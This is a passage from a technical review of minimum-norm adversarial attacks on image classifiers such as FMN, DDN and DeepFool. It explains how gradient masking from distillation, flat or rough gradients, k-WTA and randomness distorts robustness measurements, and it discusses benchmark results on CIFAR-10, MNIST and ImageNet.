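$$\nabla \ell = -\frac{1}{1+e^{L}}\,\nabla L,$$

where the fraction is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. At a margin of 5, the fraction is about 0.0067. If the designer multiplies the scores by 100, the margin becomes 500 and the fraction about $10^{-217}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores numbers down to about $10^{-45}$, so the computed gradient is exactly zero. DDN scales this gradient to length 1, which makes up for a factor of 0.0067 but can't restore a direction that rounding has erased.

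Rounding gradient entries to zero misleads even PGD in the ℓ∞ norm, which uses only the sign of each entry. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), also by Croce and Hein, explains that the sign should not depend on an entry's size, but the sign of a number rounded to zero is zero. Researchers are still studying rounding, as in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025).

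In their paper on FAB, Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 defence that used a new training loss. PGD on the cross-entropy loss left the network with 90.2% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ size 8/255. After they divided all the scores by a million, the same attack left 12.9%, or 2.5% with a larger step size. FAB left 0.3% without rescaling, because it uses differences between scores. This is only one network, but the fall from 90.2% to 12.9% can't reflect a change in its robustness, since dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't move the decision boundary.

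### Defensive distillation

The best-known defence of this kind is defensive distillation, which *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) introduced. It relies on the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, with an added constant $T$ called the temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/T}}.$$

The designer trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses its probabilities to label the training images. The designer then trains a second network with the same architecture on those labels, at the same temperature. After training, the second network runs at a temperature of 1.

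Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explain why this defense blocks attacks. Training rewards confident predictions, so the second network learns scores about 100 times larger to make up for the division by 100. The scores stay large when the division is removed after training. On MNIST, the absolute values of the ten scores added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

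In the original tests, distillation reduced an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on one network and shrank gradients by factors of up to $10^{30}$. Enlarging the scores alone would shrink the gradients of the probabilities in the same way without moving the decision boundary, but the designers took the smaller gradients as a sign that the network was less sensitive to changes in its input.

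Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by $T$ before the softmax and made two smaller changes to the attack, which is designed to alter as few pixels as possible. Against a distilled network, the modified attack produced the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images and changed 36 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels against an ordinary network. They caution that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the changes for distilled networks.

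Whether a minimum-norm attack succeeds on a distilled network depends on whether it uses the softmax probabilities or the raw scores. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack, reports that DeepFool failed because the gradient of the softmax output was almost always zero. DeepFool's formula is unaffected by the scale of the scores, so applying it to the raw scores should avoid this failure. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses the raw scores and succeeded on every image in all three norms tested.

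With randomly chosen target classes, the attack's average ℓ2 distance was 2.2 on the distilled MNIST network and 1.76 on the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, the distances were 0.60 and 0.33. The paper concludes that distillation added almost no value, although the CIFAR-10 distance nearly doubled. Since these distances are upper bounds on the minimum distance, the increase could mean either a slightly more robust network or a slightly worse attack. Saturation also doesn't explain every failure, since dividing the scores by $T$ did not make the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, succeed. The paper doesn't explain why.

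### Flat regions

Where the margin is nearly flat, the estimated distance to the decision boundary can be far too large. This can happen when the margin is computed from probabilities. For example, a classifier with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 might have a score margin of $20 - 40x$. At $x = 0$, dividing the margin by the size of its slope gives 20/40 = 0.5, which is exactly right. The difference between the two probabilities, $\tanh(10 - 20x)$, crosses zero at the same place, but at $x = 0$ its value is almost 1 and its slope is about $-1.6 \times 10^{-7}$, so the estimated distance is about six million.

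FMN's rules let it recover from this mistake. A limit of six million doesn't constrain the first step, so a step of size 1 takes the search to $x = 1$, where the classifier is wrong. FMN then cuts the limit to 1, the size of its recorded solution. If it shrinks the limit by 5% per step, it needs about 14 more steps to get down to the true distance of 0.5. DeepFool stops at its first success, so it would report a distance of 1.

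If the gradient is exactly zero, the distance estimate is infinite and the direction is 0/0, which is undefined. The outcome then depends on how the software handles 0/0. If it treats the result as no movement, FMN computes the same zero gradient at the same image until its steps run out, and then reports a failure.

Starting from an image of another class avoids this, because FMN then begins with a solution. But a flat region around the original image can still stop the search early. Once FMN shrinks the perturbation into the flat region, no gradient pushes it out again. FMN then raises its size limit but never lengthens a perturbation to fill it, so the image stays where it is. DDN stretches the perturbation to the current size, so it would cross the boundary again along the same line. Neither attack could improve the perturbation's direction while in the flat region.

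An ordinary network's loss can also be nearly flat if an attack computes it from probabilities. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* compared seven loss functions within the same attack on an undefended MNIST network. With randomly chosen target classes, the attack succeeded on every image when it used the margin between scores, but on only 44% when it used the margin between probabilities. The average gradient of the cross-entropy loss was about one millionth near the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. A fixed penalty constant can't suit both places, because one large enough to start the search is far too large near the boundary.

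A model can also be flat in some inputs only. Suppose the margin is

$$L = 0.8 - x_1 - 3\max(x_2 - 0.1,\, 0)$$

and the search starts at (0, 0). The second input has no effect until it exceeds 0.1, much like the dark pixels in the adversarially trained MNIST model from Mądry's group. The gradient is (−1, 0), so FMN changes only the first input and finds the boundary at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.8. Raising both inputs together would reach it at 0.275. Nothing in the run looks wrong: the gradient is of normal size, the estimate agrees with the result and the success test is correct. Yet the reported distance is almost three times too large.

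Some shattered gradients, such as those of thermometer encoding, are zero almost everywhere, so they mislead the search in the same way a flat region does.

### Rough gradients

A model can also have gradients that are large but point the wrong way. Consider the one-dimensional margin

$$L(x) = 1 - x + 0.05\sin(100x),$$

with the search starting at 0 and no limits on $x$. The values of $L$ never differ from the straight line $1 - x$ by more than 0.05. The slope, however, is

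$$L'(x) = -1 + 5\cos(100x),$$

which swings between −6 and +4. A wave of height $h$ and frequency $\omega$ changes the margin by at most $h$ but its slope by up to $h\omega$, so ripples too small to matter for the classification can dominate the gradient.

At the starting point the margin is 1 and the slope is +4. FMN sets its limit to 1/4 = 0.25 and moves against the gradient, to $x = -0.25$. The nearest point on the boundary is at about $x = 0.978$, so the limit is almost four times too small and the direction is wrong. The slope at −0.25 is +3.96, so the next step raises the limit to 0.57 and moves the search to −0.57, further from the boundary.

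The slope has the wrong sign wherever $\cos(100x) > 0.2$, which is 44% of all points. Large steps can still take the search past many waves and across the boundary by luck, but a search that starts at 0 and takes small steps moves into the nearest dip, at about −0.014, and stays there. The slope is zero at the bottom of the dip, so the distance estimate becomes infinite, as it does in a flat region. FMN's step size shrinks throughout the run, so a search that doesn't succeed while its steps are large will probably end in such a dip.

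With this classifier, the ripples do most of their harm before the search first crosses the boundary. The classifier is wrong between 0.978 and 1.007, right again up to 1.030, and wrong everywhere beyond that. A search returning from the far side in small steps may settle at 1.030, but that is only 5% farther than the nearest error, at 0.978.

When the model has many input dimensions, roughness usually sends the search sideways instead of backwards. Suppose the useful part of the gradient has length 1, and roughness adds a part ten times as long at right angles to it. The full gradient then has length $\sqrt{101} \approx 10$, so a step of length 1 makes only about 0.1 of useful progress, and the distance estimate is about a tenth of what it should be. Rough gradients tend to make the estimate too small, while flat regions make it too large. An estimate that is too small is the lesser problem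 for FMN, because FMN adds the current perturbation's size to the estimate at each step and so can raise its limit on the perturbation again.

### How k-winners-take-all produces roughness

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) deliberately designed a network with this kind of roughness in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. After each layer, most image classifiers apply a function called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) activation instead keeps the $k$ largest values in the whole layer and sets the rest to zero. Xiao and colleagues mostly kept the top 10% or 20%.

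A small change in the input can alter which values win. Suppose a layer's values are (2.00, 1.01, 1.00), $k$ is 2, and a unit in the next layer weights them by 1, 3 and −4. The activation keeps the first two values, and the unit outputs 2.00 + 3.03 = 5.03. If a tiny change in the input makes the values (2.00, 1.00, 1.01), the activation keeps the third value instead of the second, and the output drops to 2.00 − 4.04 = −2.04. With ReLU, the same change would move the output only from 1.03 to 0.96.

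In general, when value $j$ replaces value $i$, the next layer's input jumps by

$$(W_j - W_i)\,x^*,$$

where $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the weights attached to the two values and $x^*$ is their common size at the moment of the swap. The jump doesn't shrink as the change in the input becomes smaller. Keeping fewer winners makes it larger, because the last value to qualify is then larger. A swap in an early layer also alters the values that later layers rank, so it can set off further swaps.

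Between swaps, the network is a linear function with an ordinary gradient, but that gradient applies only to the current set of winners and contains no information about the jumps. If the output in the example were the margin, the classifier would go from right to wrong at the swap without the margin passing through zero. A misclassified image could therefore lie very close to the current one even when the estimated distance to the boundary, $L/\|g\|_q$, is large.

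Xiao and colleagues proved that the wider a randomly initialised layer is, the smaller the change in direction needed to alter its winners. They also plotted the loss around test images and found it far more jagged than in ReLU networks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) calls the resulting division of the input space "chaotic" and agrees that it destroys useful gradient information.

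Their tests on CIFAR-10 included two minimum-norm attacks. The table gives robust accuracy at ℓ∞ size 0.031 for two networks without adversarial training.

| Activation | No attack | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| k-WTA, top 10% | 89.3% | 13.3% | 27.9% | 55.6% |

DeepFool did worst on the k-WTA network, as expected, since it relies most on the linear approximation. But the comparison is only suggestive because the attacks ran for different numbers of steps. PGD took 40 steps, DeepFool took 20, and the Carlini–Wagner attack had five rounds of at most 20 steps, far fewer than usual. Later attacks that smoothed the loss did much better against k-WTA.

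Protection against rescaling doesn't help here. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* introduces the difference-of-logits ratio, a loss that stays the same when a designer multiplies the scores by a constant. This loss performed best on average in a large comparison, but the paper warns that it can do poorly on discontinuous classifiers such as k-WTA.

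### Random models and lucky draws

A model that draws fresh random numbers at each pass also misleads the search. Suppose the true slope is −1 and each gradient the attacker computes includes random noise with a standard deviation of 5. The computed slope then has the wrong sign 42% of the time, almost the same share as in the sine example. But here the errors aren't tied to particular places, so the search doesn't settle in a dip. If every step has the same length, it takes an average of 58 steps forward for every 42 back and drifts slowly towards the boundary.

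A random defence may have a loss surface that is rough as well as noisy. Eustratiadis and colleagues found that the loss surfaces of several random defences stayed rough after the attacker averaged over the model's randomness.

Randomness also undermines the success test, and this causes the opposite error: a reported distance that is too small. Suppose the model misclassifies some nearby image in only 1% of draws. If the attack tests images like this $n$ times, the chance of at least one error is

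$$1 - 0.99^n.$$

If a randomized model misclassifies an image in 1% of random draws, an attack that runs $n = 1{,}000$ tests has a 99.996% chance of seeing at least one error. The attack records that error as a solution, although the model would usually classify the same image correctly. Even ten tests per image give about a 10% chance of such a false success, which would affect about 100 images in a test set of 1,000.

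The error in the reported distance depends on how quickly the model's mistakes become common as the perturbation grows. Let the margin at distance $r$ be $1 - r$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The model then errs half the time at a distance of 1 and 1% of the time at 0.30. An attack that tests often enough near 0.30 will report that distance, which is less than a third of the distance at which the model errs half the time.

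FMN's rules make this worse. After each success, FMN lowers its limit to the size of its best solution or less, so one lucky draw moves later tests closer to the original image, where another can reduce the recorded distance again. If a lucky draw causes an error on the original image itself, the recorded distance and the limit both become zero. This ends the search, because FMN from then on changes the limit only by percentages, which leaves it at zero.

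Athalye and colleagues' stricter test, which requires errors on ten passes out of ten, rules out nearly all images that would succeed by chance. An image that the model misclassifies 1% of the time would pass with a probability of $10^{-20}$. But in the same noise model, an image must be at a distance of about 1.69 to have a 90% chance of passing. The minimum distance for a randomized model therefore depends on how often the evaluator requires it to err.

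Minimum-norm attacks are poorly suited to a strict test because they target the decision boundary, where a randomised model errs only about half the time. A fixed-budget attack can use its full perturbation budget to make errors more reliable. Croce and Hein consider the cross-entropy loss advantageous against randomised defences because maximising it keeps lowering the model's confidence in the true class, even after the first misclassification.

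### Which failures fixed-budget attacks share

Wrong gradient directions mislead fixed-budget attacks just as they mislead minimum-norm attacks. In the sine example, a PGD attack with a budget of 1 can use any point from −1 to 1, including part of the region where the classifier is wrong. But with small steps and a random start, it would succeed only if it started in the last dip before 1, which happens about 2% of the time. Lucky draws also affect PGD, because a single accidental error within the budget counts as a success and lowers the measured robust accuracy.

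Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, describe several of the same problems for attacks with a set budget, including zero gradients, noisy gradients and flat regions that trap the search. They point out that an attack trapped in such a region can be expected to fail even with an unlimited budget, although the permitted inputs then include images of every class. Similarly, when a tiny gradient gives FMN a limit so large that it allows any image, the search direction may still not lead to one that the model misclassifies.

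Other failures arise only because FMN adjusts its limit during the search, whereas PGD stays within a fixed budget. In the sine example, FMN's first limit of 0.25 excludes every misclassified point, but a PGD attack with a budget of 1 can reach some from the start. In a nearly flat region, FMN's limit can be so large that its first step goes far past the boundary. On a random model, a lucky draw shrinks FMN's limit for the rest of the run.

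The starting point also matters. PGD usually starts at a random point within its budget, which may already lie outside a small flat region. FMN normally starts at the original image, so it computes its first direction and distance estimate where Pintor and colleagues suspect that some robust models have flat or noisy gradients. However, FMN trailed slightly on those models even when the researchers kept, for each image, the better result from the two kinds of starting point, so a bad distance estimate at the original image can't be the whole explanation.

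## What tests on robust models show in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms

Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with four earlier minimum-norm attacks on seven image classifiers. In ℓ2 and ℓ∞, FMN usually found the smallest perturbations or tied for the smallest, and most of its clear losses were on two MNIST models. Similarly, in later tests FMN did well on most adversarially trained models and worse on a few models with other defences.

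### The 2021 experiments

Four of the seven models classify MNIST digits. One has no defence, one is the ℓ∞ adversarially trained model from Mądry's group, and one was adversarially trained in ℓ2. The fourth went through certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the loss under any perturbation of a set size, instead of the loss under one attack. The other three classify CIFAR-10 images. Two of them were adversarially trained in ℓ∞ and one in ℓ2.

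Pintor and colleagues used 1,000 test images from each dataset and allowed about 1,000 forward passes per run. They report the median distance for each attack, so a median of 0.94 means the attack fooled the model on half the images with perturbations of 0.94 or less.

The attacks were tuned in two ways. Per-image tuning ran each attack 10 to 16 times on every image, with different settings or starting points, and kept the smallest perturbation. For FMN this meant two values of $\gamma$, three step sizes and two starting points, or 12 runs. Dataset-level tuning applied the setting that worked best overall to every image, which is closer to what a user with limited computing time would do.

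The table shows the median distances for three of the models when the attacker accepts any wrong class. The first number in each cell comes from per-image tuning and the second from dataset-level tuning.

| Norm | Attack | MNIST, ℓ∞-trained | MNIST, certified | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | FMN | 1.23 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 1.56 | 0.61 / 0.67 |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 1.71 / 2.01 | 0.79 / 1.15 | 0.64 / 0.66 |
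| ℓ2 | Brendel–Bethge | 1.34 / 1.82 | 1.61 / 4.57 | 0.63 / 0.86 |
| ℓ2 | FAB | 1.36 / 1.59 | 2.97 / 16.30 | 0.66 / 0.77 |
| ℓ2 | Carlini–Wagner | 4.22 / 5.15 | no value | 0.67 / 0.86 |
| ℓ∞ | FMN | 0.339 / 0.357 | 0.404 / 0.408 | 0.032 / 0.034 |
| ℓ∞ | Brendel–Bethge | 0.330 / 0.336 | 0.402 / 0.409 | 0.032 / 0.044 |
| ℓ∞ | FAB | 0.337 / 0.365 | 0.421 / 0.900 | 0.033 / 0.038 |

With per-image tuning, FMN had the smallest median perturbation, or tied for it, on six of the seven models in ℓ2 and five of the seven in ℓ∞. Other attacks did better on the certified MNIST model in both norms and on the ℓ∞-trained MNIST model in ℓ∞. The gap was large only in ℓ2, where FMN's median of 0.94 on the certified model was 19% larger than DDN's 0.79.

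With dataset-level tuning, FMN came first or tied on four models in ℓ2 and six in ℓ∞. In ℓ∞, it trailed by the most in targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance. On the ℓ∞-trained MNIST model, FMN's median targeted perturbation was 0.426, 18% larger than the Brendel–Bethge attack's 0.361.

FMN also did at least as well as PGD on two undefended ImageNet models. At an ℓ2 perturbation size of 0.15, FMN fooled the models on about 66% of images, compared with about 62% for PGD. At an ℓ∞ size of 0.0004, it beat PGD by four percentage points on one model and tied on the other. These results make it unlikely that FMN is generally weak in these two norms.

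Even a small error in distance can matter where robust accuracy falls quickly. On the ℓ∞-trained MNIST model, the best evaluation known in 2021 gave 88.0% robust accuracy at perturbation size 0.30, but judging by the Brendel–Bethge median, at most about half the images survive at 0.33. Accuracy therefore falls by about 38 points over a distance of 0.03. FMN's median is 0.009 longer, and if accuracy fell at a steady rate, that error would add about 11 points to the robust accuracy measured near 0.33. The error matters little at the usual size of 0.30, since Pintor and colleagues found FMN's robust accuracies in line with the best evaluations.

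### Do flat regions and noisy gradients explain the losses?

Pintor and colleagues suggested that noisy gradients and flat regions around the clean images might hinder FMN's first steps. They did not measure the gradients, but the distances and query counts they reported allow an indirect test of this explanation.

The attacks' results differ most on the two MNIST models where FMN lost with per-image tuning. On the undefended MNIST model, the ℓ2 medians of all five attacks lie between 1.41 and 1.49. They range from 1.23 to 4.22 on the ℓ∞-trained model and from 0.79 to 2.97 on the certified model, which has no value for Carlini–Wagner. Something about these two models evidently misleads gradient-based searches. FMN was affected less than most of the other attacks, with the best ℓ2 result on one model and the second best on the other.

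On the ℓ∞-trained MNIST model, the starting point seems to matter. DDN and Carlini–Wagner start from the clean image, and they had the two largest ℓ2 medians, 1.71 and 4.22. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image, FAB had random starting points, and FMN ran from both a clean and a misclassified image. These three attacks had medians between 1.23 and 1.36. One would expect this pattern if the area around the clean images were flat.

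The speed of the attacks supports the same conclusion. The Brendel–Bethge attack came within 10% of its final ℓ2 median after 24 forward passes, compared with 20 on the undefended model. DDN needed 136 instead of 12, and FMN needed 94 instead of 16. FMN's second starting point may therefore have kept it from failing in ℓ2, although Pintor and colleagues do not report which starting point gave better results.

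The certified model doesn't fit this pattern. DDN, which starts from the clean image, had the smallest median ℓ2 perturbation there, and the Brendel–Bethge attack's median was twice as large. A flat region could still explain why FMN did worse than DDN, because DDN can leave a flat region where FMN would stop. But FMN may instead have reduced its step size too early. It came within 10% of its final median after 190 forward passes and DDN after 474, so DDN was still improving when FMN had nearly finished.

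Comparing norms also weakens the explanation that poor gradients near the clean images caused FMN's losses. The gradient at a clean image is the same in every norm. Yet on the certified model, FMN's median ℓ1 perturbation was 1.96, compared with 5.44 for the Brendel–Bethge attack. In ℓ0, FMN changed a median of 5 pixels, compared with 94 for the Brendel–Bethge attack. On the ℓ∞-trained MNIST model, FMN won in ℓ2 and lost in ℓ∞. If the explanation is right, poor gradients must do more harm in some norms than in others.

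Flat regions may hurt attacks more in ℓ∞ than in ℓ2 because the best ℓ∞ perturbation usually changes nearly every pixel, so each pixel with a zero gradient weakens the attack. An ℓ2 attack can instead concentrate on a few pixels with nonzero gradients. The 2021 experiments don't test this explanation directly.

With dataset-level tuning, FMN also did worse than DDN on the undefended MNIST model. Its median ℓ2 norm was 1.61, about 10% higher than DDN's 1.47. With per-image tuning, FMN did slightly better than DDN, at 1.41 against 1.46. A poor choice of settings can thus produce a gap of this size without any obfuscation. Settings matter even more on the certified model, where FMN's median ℓ2 norm rose from 0.94 with per-image tuning to 1.56 with dataset-level tuning.

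Pintor and colleagues compared FMN only with other attacks, not with the true minimum distances, so their results don't show how much of each median is error. For the certified model, the designers' claim of 94.3% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ size of 0.3 gives a rough lower limit. If the claim holds for even half the images, the true ℓ∞ median is at least 0.3. A perturbation's ℓ2 norm is never smaller than its ℓ∞ norm, so the true ℓ2 median would lie between 0.3 and DDN's 0.79. Even the best attack could therefore be far from the minimum.

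### The ℓ∞-trained MNIST model

The ℓ∞-trained MNIST model is the best-studied case of a robust model with partly flat gradients. Its first layer outputs zero for any pixel below a threshold. This reduces accuracy only slightly because nearly every pixel in an MNIST image is black or white.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, point out that a much simpler defence gives similar robustness in ℓ∞. It sets every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1 before classification. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so rounding returns both to their original values. Only grey pixels, with values between 0.2 and 0.8, can cross the cut-off.

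This protection is much weaker in ℓ2. Suppose dark pixels don't affect the trained model until they exceed 0.3. An attacker who raises 16 black pixels just past this threshold needs an ℓ2 norm of about $0.3 \times \sqrt{16} = 1.2$, close to FMN's median of 1.23. Raising all 784 pixels by the same amount would need an ℓ2 norm of 8.4. An attacker can therefore keep the ℓ2 norm low by changing only a few pixels, but the ℓ∞ norm exceeds 0.3 however few black pixels are raised past the threshold.

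Schott and colleagues found that the model's minimum perturbations in ℓ2 and ℓ0 were as small as those of undefended networks. Because gradient masking could have hidden small perturbations, they ran many attacks and kept the smallest perturbation found for each image. They included the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's predicted class and moves from a misclassified image towards the original. They also ran the gradient-based attacks with estimated gradients, changing one input value at a time and measuring how the scores changed. If the change to a pixel is large enough to cross the threshold, the estimate can detect an effect that the exact gradient misses.

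The medians from Pintor and colleagues agree with this finding. With per-image tuning, the smallest ℓ2 median was 1.23 on the ℓ∞-trained model and 1.41 on the undefended one. In ℓ0, the smallest medians were 8 and 7 pixels. FMN thus found small ℓ2 perturbations using gradients alone. The Carlini–Wagner attack had ℓ2 medians of 4.22 and 1.49, so with that attack alone, the ℓ∞-trained model would have seemed almost three times as robust in ℓ2 as the undefended one, when by the smallest medians it was slightly less robust.

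Small ℓ2 distances are not themselves a sign of obfuscation. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that they are to be expected in a model trained for ℓ∞. They consider two classes of points that lie on two spheres with the same centre and radii $r_1 < r_2$. The boundary that is safest in ℓ2 runs halfway between the spheres. The safest boundary in ℓ∞ has a different shape and comes within an ℓ2 distance $\Delta$ of the inner sphere, where $\Delta$ is the positive solution of

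$$\Delta^2\,(d+3) = r_2^2 - r_1^2 - 4r_1\Delta$$

and $d$ is the number of dimensions. With radii of 1 and 3 and 784 dimensions, $\Delta$ is about 0.1, while the boundary safest in ℓ2 keeps a distance of 1. The distance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the dimension grows.

Schott and colleagues described the model's weakness in ℓ2 as overfitting to the ℓ∞ norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell disagree and say that the model "performed exactly as intended". They note that a model proposed by Schott and colleagues has the opposite weakness, with 80% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks and only 8% under ℓ∞ attacks. The sphere example is much simpler than real images, but it shows that a model can be robust in ℓ∞ and weak in ℓ2 even if its gradients are perfectly reliable.

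Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also claim that the adversarial training used by Mądry's group produces obfuscated gradients, contrary to the judgement of Athalye and colleagues. They report that it fails one of the criteria Athalye and colleagues proposed for detecting obfuscation. This is weak evidence by itself, since failing one is a warning sign, not proof. The claim comes from a discussion of how artificial datasets help diagnose learning methods, so it may not apply to the MNIST model.

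Their gradient-free attack gives more direct evidence about the MNIST model. For each test image, the attack moves every other test image to the nearest point within ℓ∞ distance 0.3 of the original. It succeeds if the model labels any of these points differently from the original. This simple search reduced the model's accuracy to 90.6%, while the best white-box attack of the time, which was much more sophisticated, reduced it to 88.79%.

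These numbers could mean that few images have an adversarial example within 0.3, so even a crude search finds most of them. They could also mean that the gradient is of little use to white-box attackers, but the model's history favours the first explanation. Mądry and colleagues reported an accuracy of more than 89% against their strongest attacks, and four years later the best evaluation still measured 88.0%. In contrast, new attacks reduced the accuracy of several defences with obfuscated gradients to 0% almost at once.

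Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also found that an iterative gradient attack similar to PGD reduced the model's accuracy to 0% when they raised the ℓ∞ limit to 0.5. The attack would have failed if the gradients were useless everywhere. The model's gradients are flat for many pixels, which misleads some attacks, but there is no sign that they hide many adversarial examples at the usual ℓ∞ size.

### FMN in a larger benchmark

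Cinà and colleagues tested FMN on a wider range of defences in the 2025 version of their benchmark. They ran each attack with its default settings on all the CIFAR-10 test images and limited it to 2,000 queries per image, counting both forward and backward passes. To include fixed-budget attacks, they searched for the smallest perturbation size at which each one succeeded. They doubled or halved the size until they had one that worked and one that didn't, then narrowed the interval between them.

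The benchmark's optimality score compares an attack's robust-accuracy curve with the curve built from the smallest distance any attack found for each image. An attack scores 100% if it matches the smallest distance on every image, and its score is lower the further its curve lies above the best one.

In ℓ2, DDN came first with an average of 92.9% over five models, and FMN came fifth with 90.8%. In ℓ∞, a targeted version of Auto-PGD (APGD) came first with 97.6%. APGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and the targeted version tries several wrong classes in turn. FMN was outside the top five. Its scores on the five models average 90.4%, just below the 90.8% of PDPGD in fifth place.

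The averages hide large differences between models, so the next table gives each model's scores in per cent. One model is undefended. Two had forms of adversarial training, one of which also teaches the model to be less confident on perturbed images. A fourth had certified training, and the fifth uses the k-WTA activation from Xiao and colleagues. Cinà and colleagues included the fifth model specifically as a defence with obfuscated gradients.

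| Model | DDN, ℓ2 | FMN, ℓ2 | FAB, ℓ2 | Targeted APGD, ℓ∞ | FMN, ℓ∞ | FAB, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0 | 97.5 | 96.9 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 96.6 | 96.4 | 95.6 | 99.8 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Adversarial training with confidence control | 97.9 | 93.7 | 97.4 | 96.2 | 95.1 | 98.4 |
| Certified training | 88.7 | 85.2 | 86.1 | 97.6 | 80.0 | 96.6 |
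| k-WTA | 83.2 | 81.2 | 1.2 | 94.7 | 81.1 | 0.6 |

FMN trails targeted APGD by an average of 7.2 points in ℓ∞, and the certified and k-WTA models account for 87% of that gap. On the other three models, the average difference is 1.6 points. The ImageNet benchmark results fit this pattern. On one undefended model and three adversarially trained ones, FMN ranked third in ℓ∞ and fourth in ℓ2.

#### The k-WTA model

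The k-WTA results show most clearly how obfuscated gradients affect minimum-norm attacks. FAB scored at least 95% in both norms on the undefended and adversarially trained models but about 1% on k-WTA. It still fooled the k-WTA model on more than 98% of images, but its adversarial examples were very far from the originals. DeepFool also scored about 1%. Both attacks rely on a linear approximation, which does not capture the jumps in a k-WTA network.

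Attacks that use the gradient mainly for direction did better. In ℓ2, DDN scored 83.2%, and the best of three FMN implementations scored 83.7%. ALMA also needs only a direction, but it scored 37.6%, compared with more than 98% on both the undefended model and the adversarially trained model with extra data. So relying less on the distance estimate helps but doesn't guarantee a good result.

The best attack on k-WTA was APGD, which scored 95.8% in both norms. It beat FMN by at least 12 points, even though it doesn't average the gradient over perturbed inputs. Some of FMN's shortfall on this model therefore comes from its search method, and a better search could recover that part without smoothing. But none of the 20 attacks in the benchmark uses loss smoothing, so they could all have missed the same nearby adversarial examples, and APGD's score doesn't show that it came close to the true minimum.

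#### The certified model

FMN scored low on the certified CIFAR-10 model in the ℓ∞ norm. It had similar trouble with the certified MNIST model in 2021. Both models come from the same work on certified training by Zhang, Chen and colleagues.

In ℓ2, the original implementation of FMN succeeded on only 92.1% of images, although the benchmark set no limit on the perturbation's size. An attack that stopped after a single forward pass still counted as successful on 61% of images, so the model misclassifies about that many without any attack. The 7.9% on which FMN failed are therefore about a fifth of the images that the model initially got right. A search that starts in a completely flat region would fail in this way, but a fault in the implementation could also be responsible. Another implementation of FMN succeeded on 98.1% of images and had an optimality score of 85.2%, compared with 74.7%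 for the original.

The ℓ∞ results are harder to explain by poor gradients near the clean images. The fast gradient sign method, which takes one step from the clean image, scored 84.1% on the certified model with about 60 queries per image, while FMN scored 80.0% with nearly 2,000. If the gradient at the clean image were zero or pointed in a random direction, the one-step attack should have done badly.

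FMN's step size is a more likely cause here. Pintor and colleagues tuned it for each image or dataset, while Cinà and colleagues kept the default settings, which may suit some models better than others. FMN also failed outright on 2.7% of all images in ℓ∞, about 7% of those that the model initially classified correctly. If those images were otherwise typical, the failures would account for about 7 of the 20 points missing from its score. The rest comes from successful perturbations that were larger than necessary.

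### Combining minimum-norm attacks

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues tested whether a combination of minimum-norm attacks could replace AutoAttack, RobustBench's standard set of attacks. AutoAttack runs two versions of APGD, then FAB, then the Square attack, which uses no gradients. It measures robust accuracy at one chosen perturbation size.

Scionis and colleagues used 17 robust models to build their attack combinations, repeatedly giving more queries to the attack that most improved the average optimality score per query. They then tested the combinations on 13 other models, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. The largest combination used 12,000 queries per image.

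At AutoAttack's usual ℓ2 perturbation sizes, the combination matched or lowered AutoAttack's robust accuracy on all 13 models, by 1.5 points on average. The largest difference was on an ImageNet model, where robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination. In ℓ∞, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 models, but the average difference was 0.2 points in AutoAttack's favour, or two of the 1,000 test images.

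The ℓ∞ result also depends on how one compares the attacks. The combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models in ℓ∞ and 12 of the 13 in ℓ2 when measured by the optimality score, which covers the whole robust-accuracy curve. Scionis and colleagues had chosen the combination to do well on the whole curve, so a comparison at a single perturbation size favours AutoAttack.

The combinations include FMN in ℓ∞ but not in ℓ2, the reverse of what its rankings might suggest. The ℓ2 combination consists of ALMA, PDGD and APGDmin, with no FMN or DDN runs. In ℓ∞, FMN is included at every level of computing time, with 800 of the first 4,000 queries and 1,000 of the 12,000. An attack is included because it finds perturbations that the others miss, so a high individual score is neither necessary nor sufficient.

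In ℓ∞, AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by only 0.2 points more than the gradient-based combination. AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square attack, which should have an advantage wherever obfuscated gradients make gradient-based attacks miss many adversarial examples. Severe obfuscation at the usual ℓ∞ perturbation sizes therefore seems unlikely in these models, most of which were adversarially trained, unless the Square attack missed the same examples.

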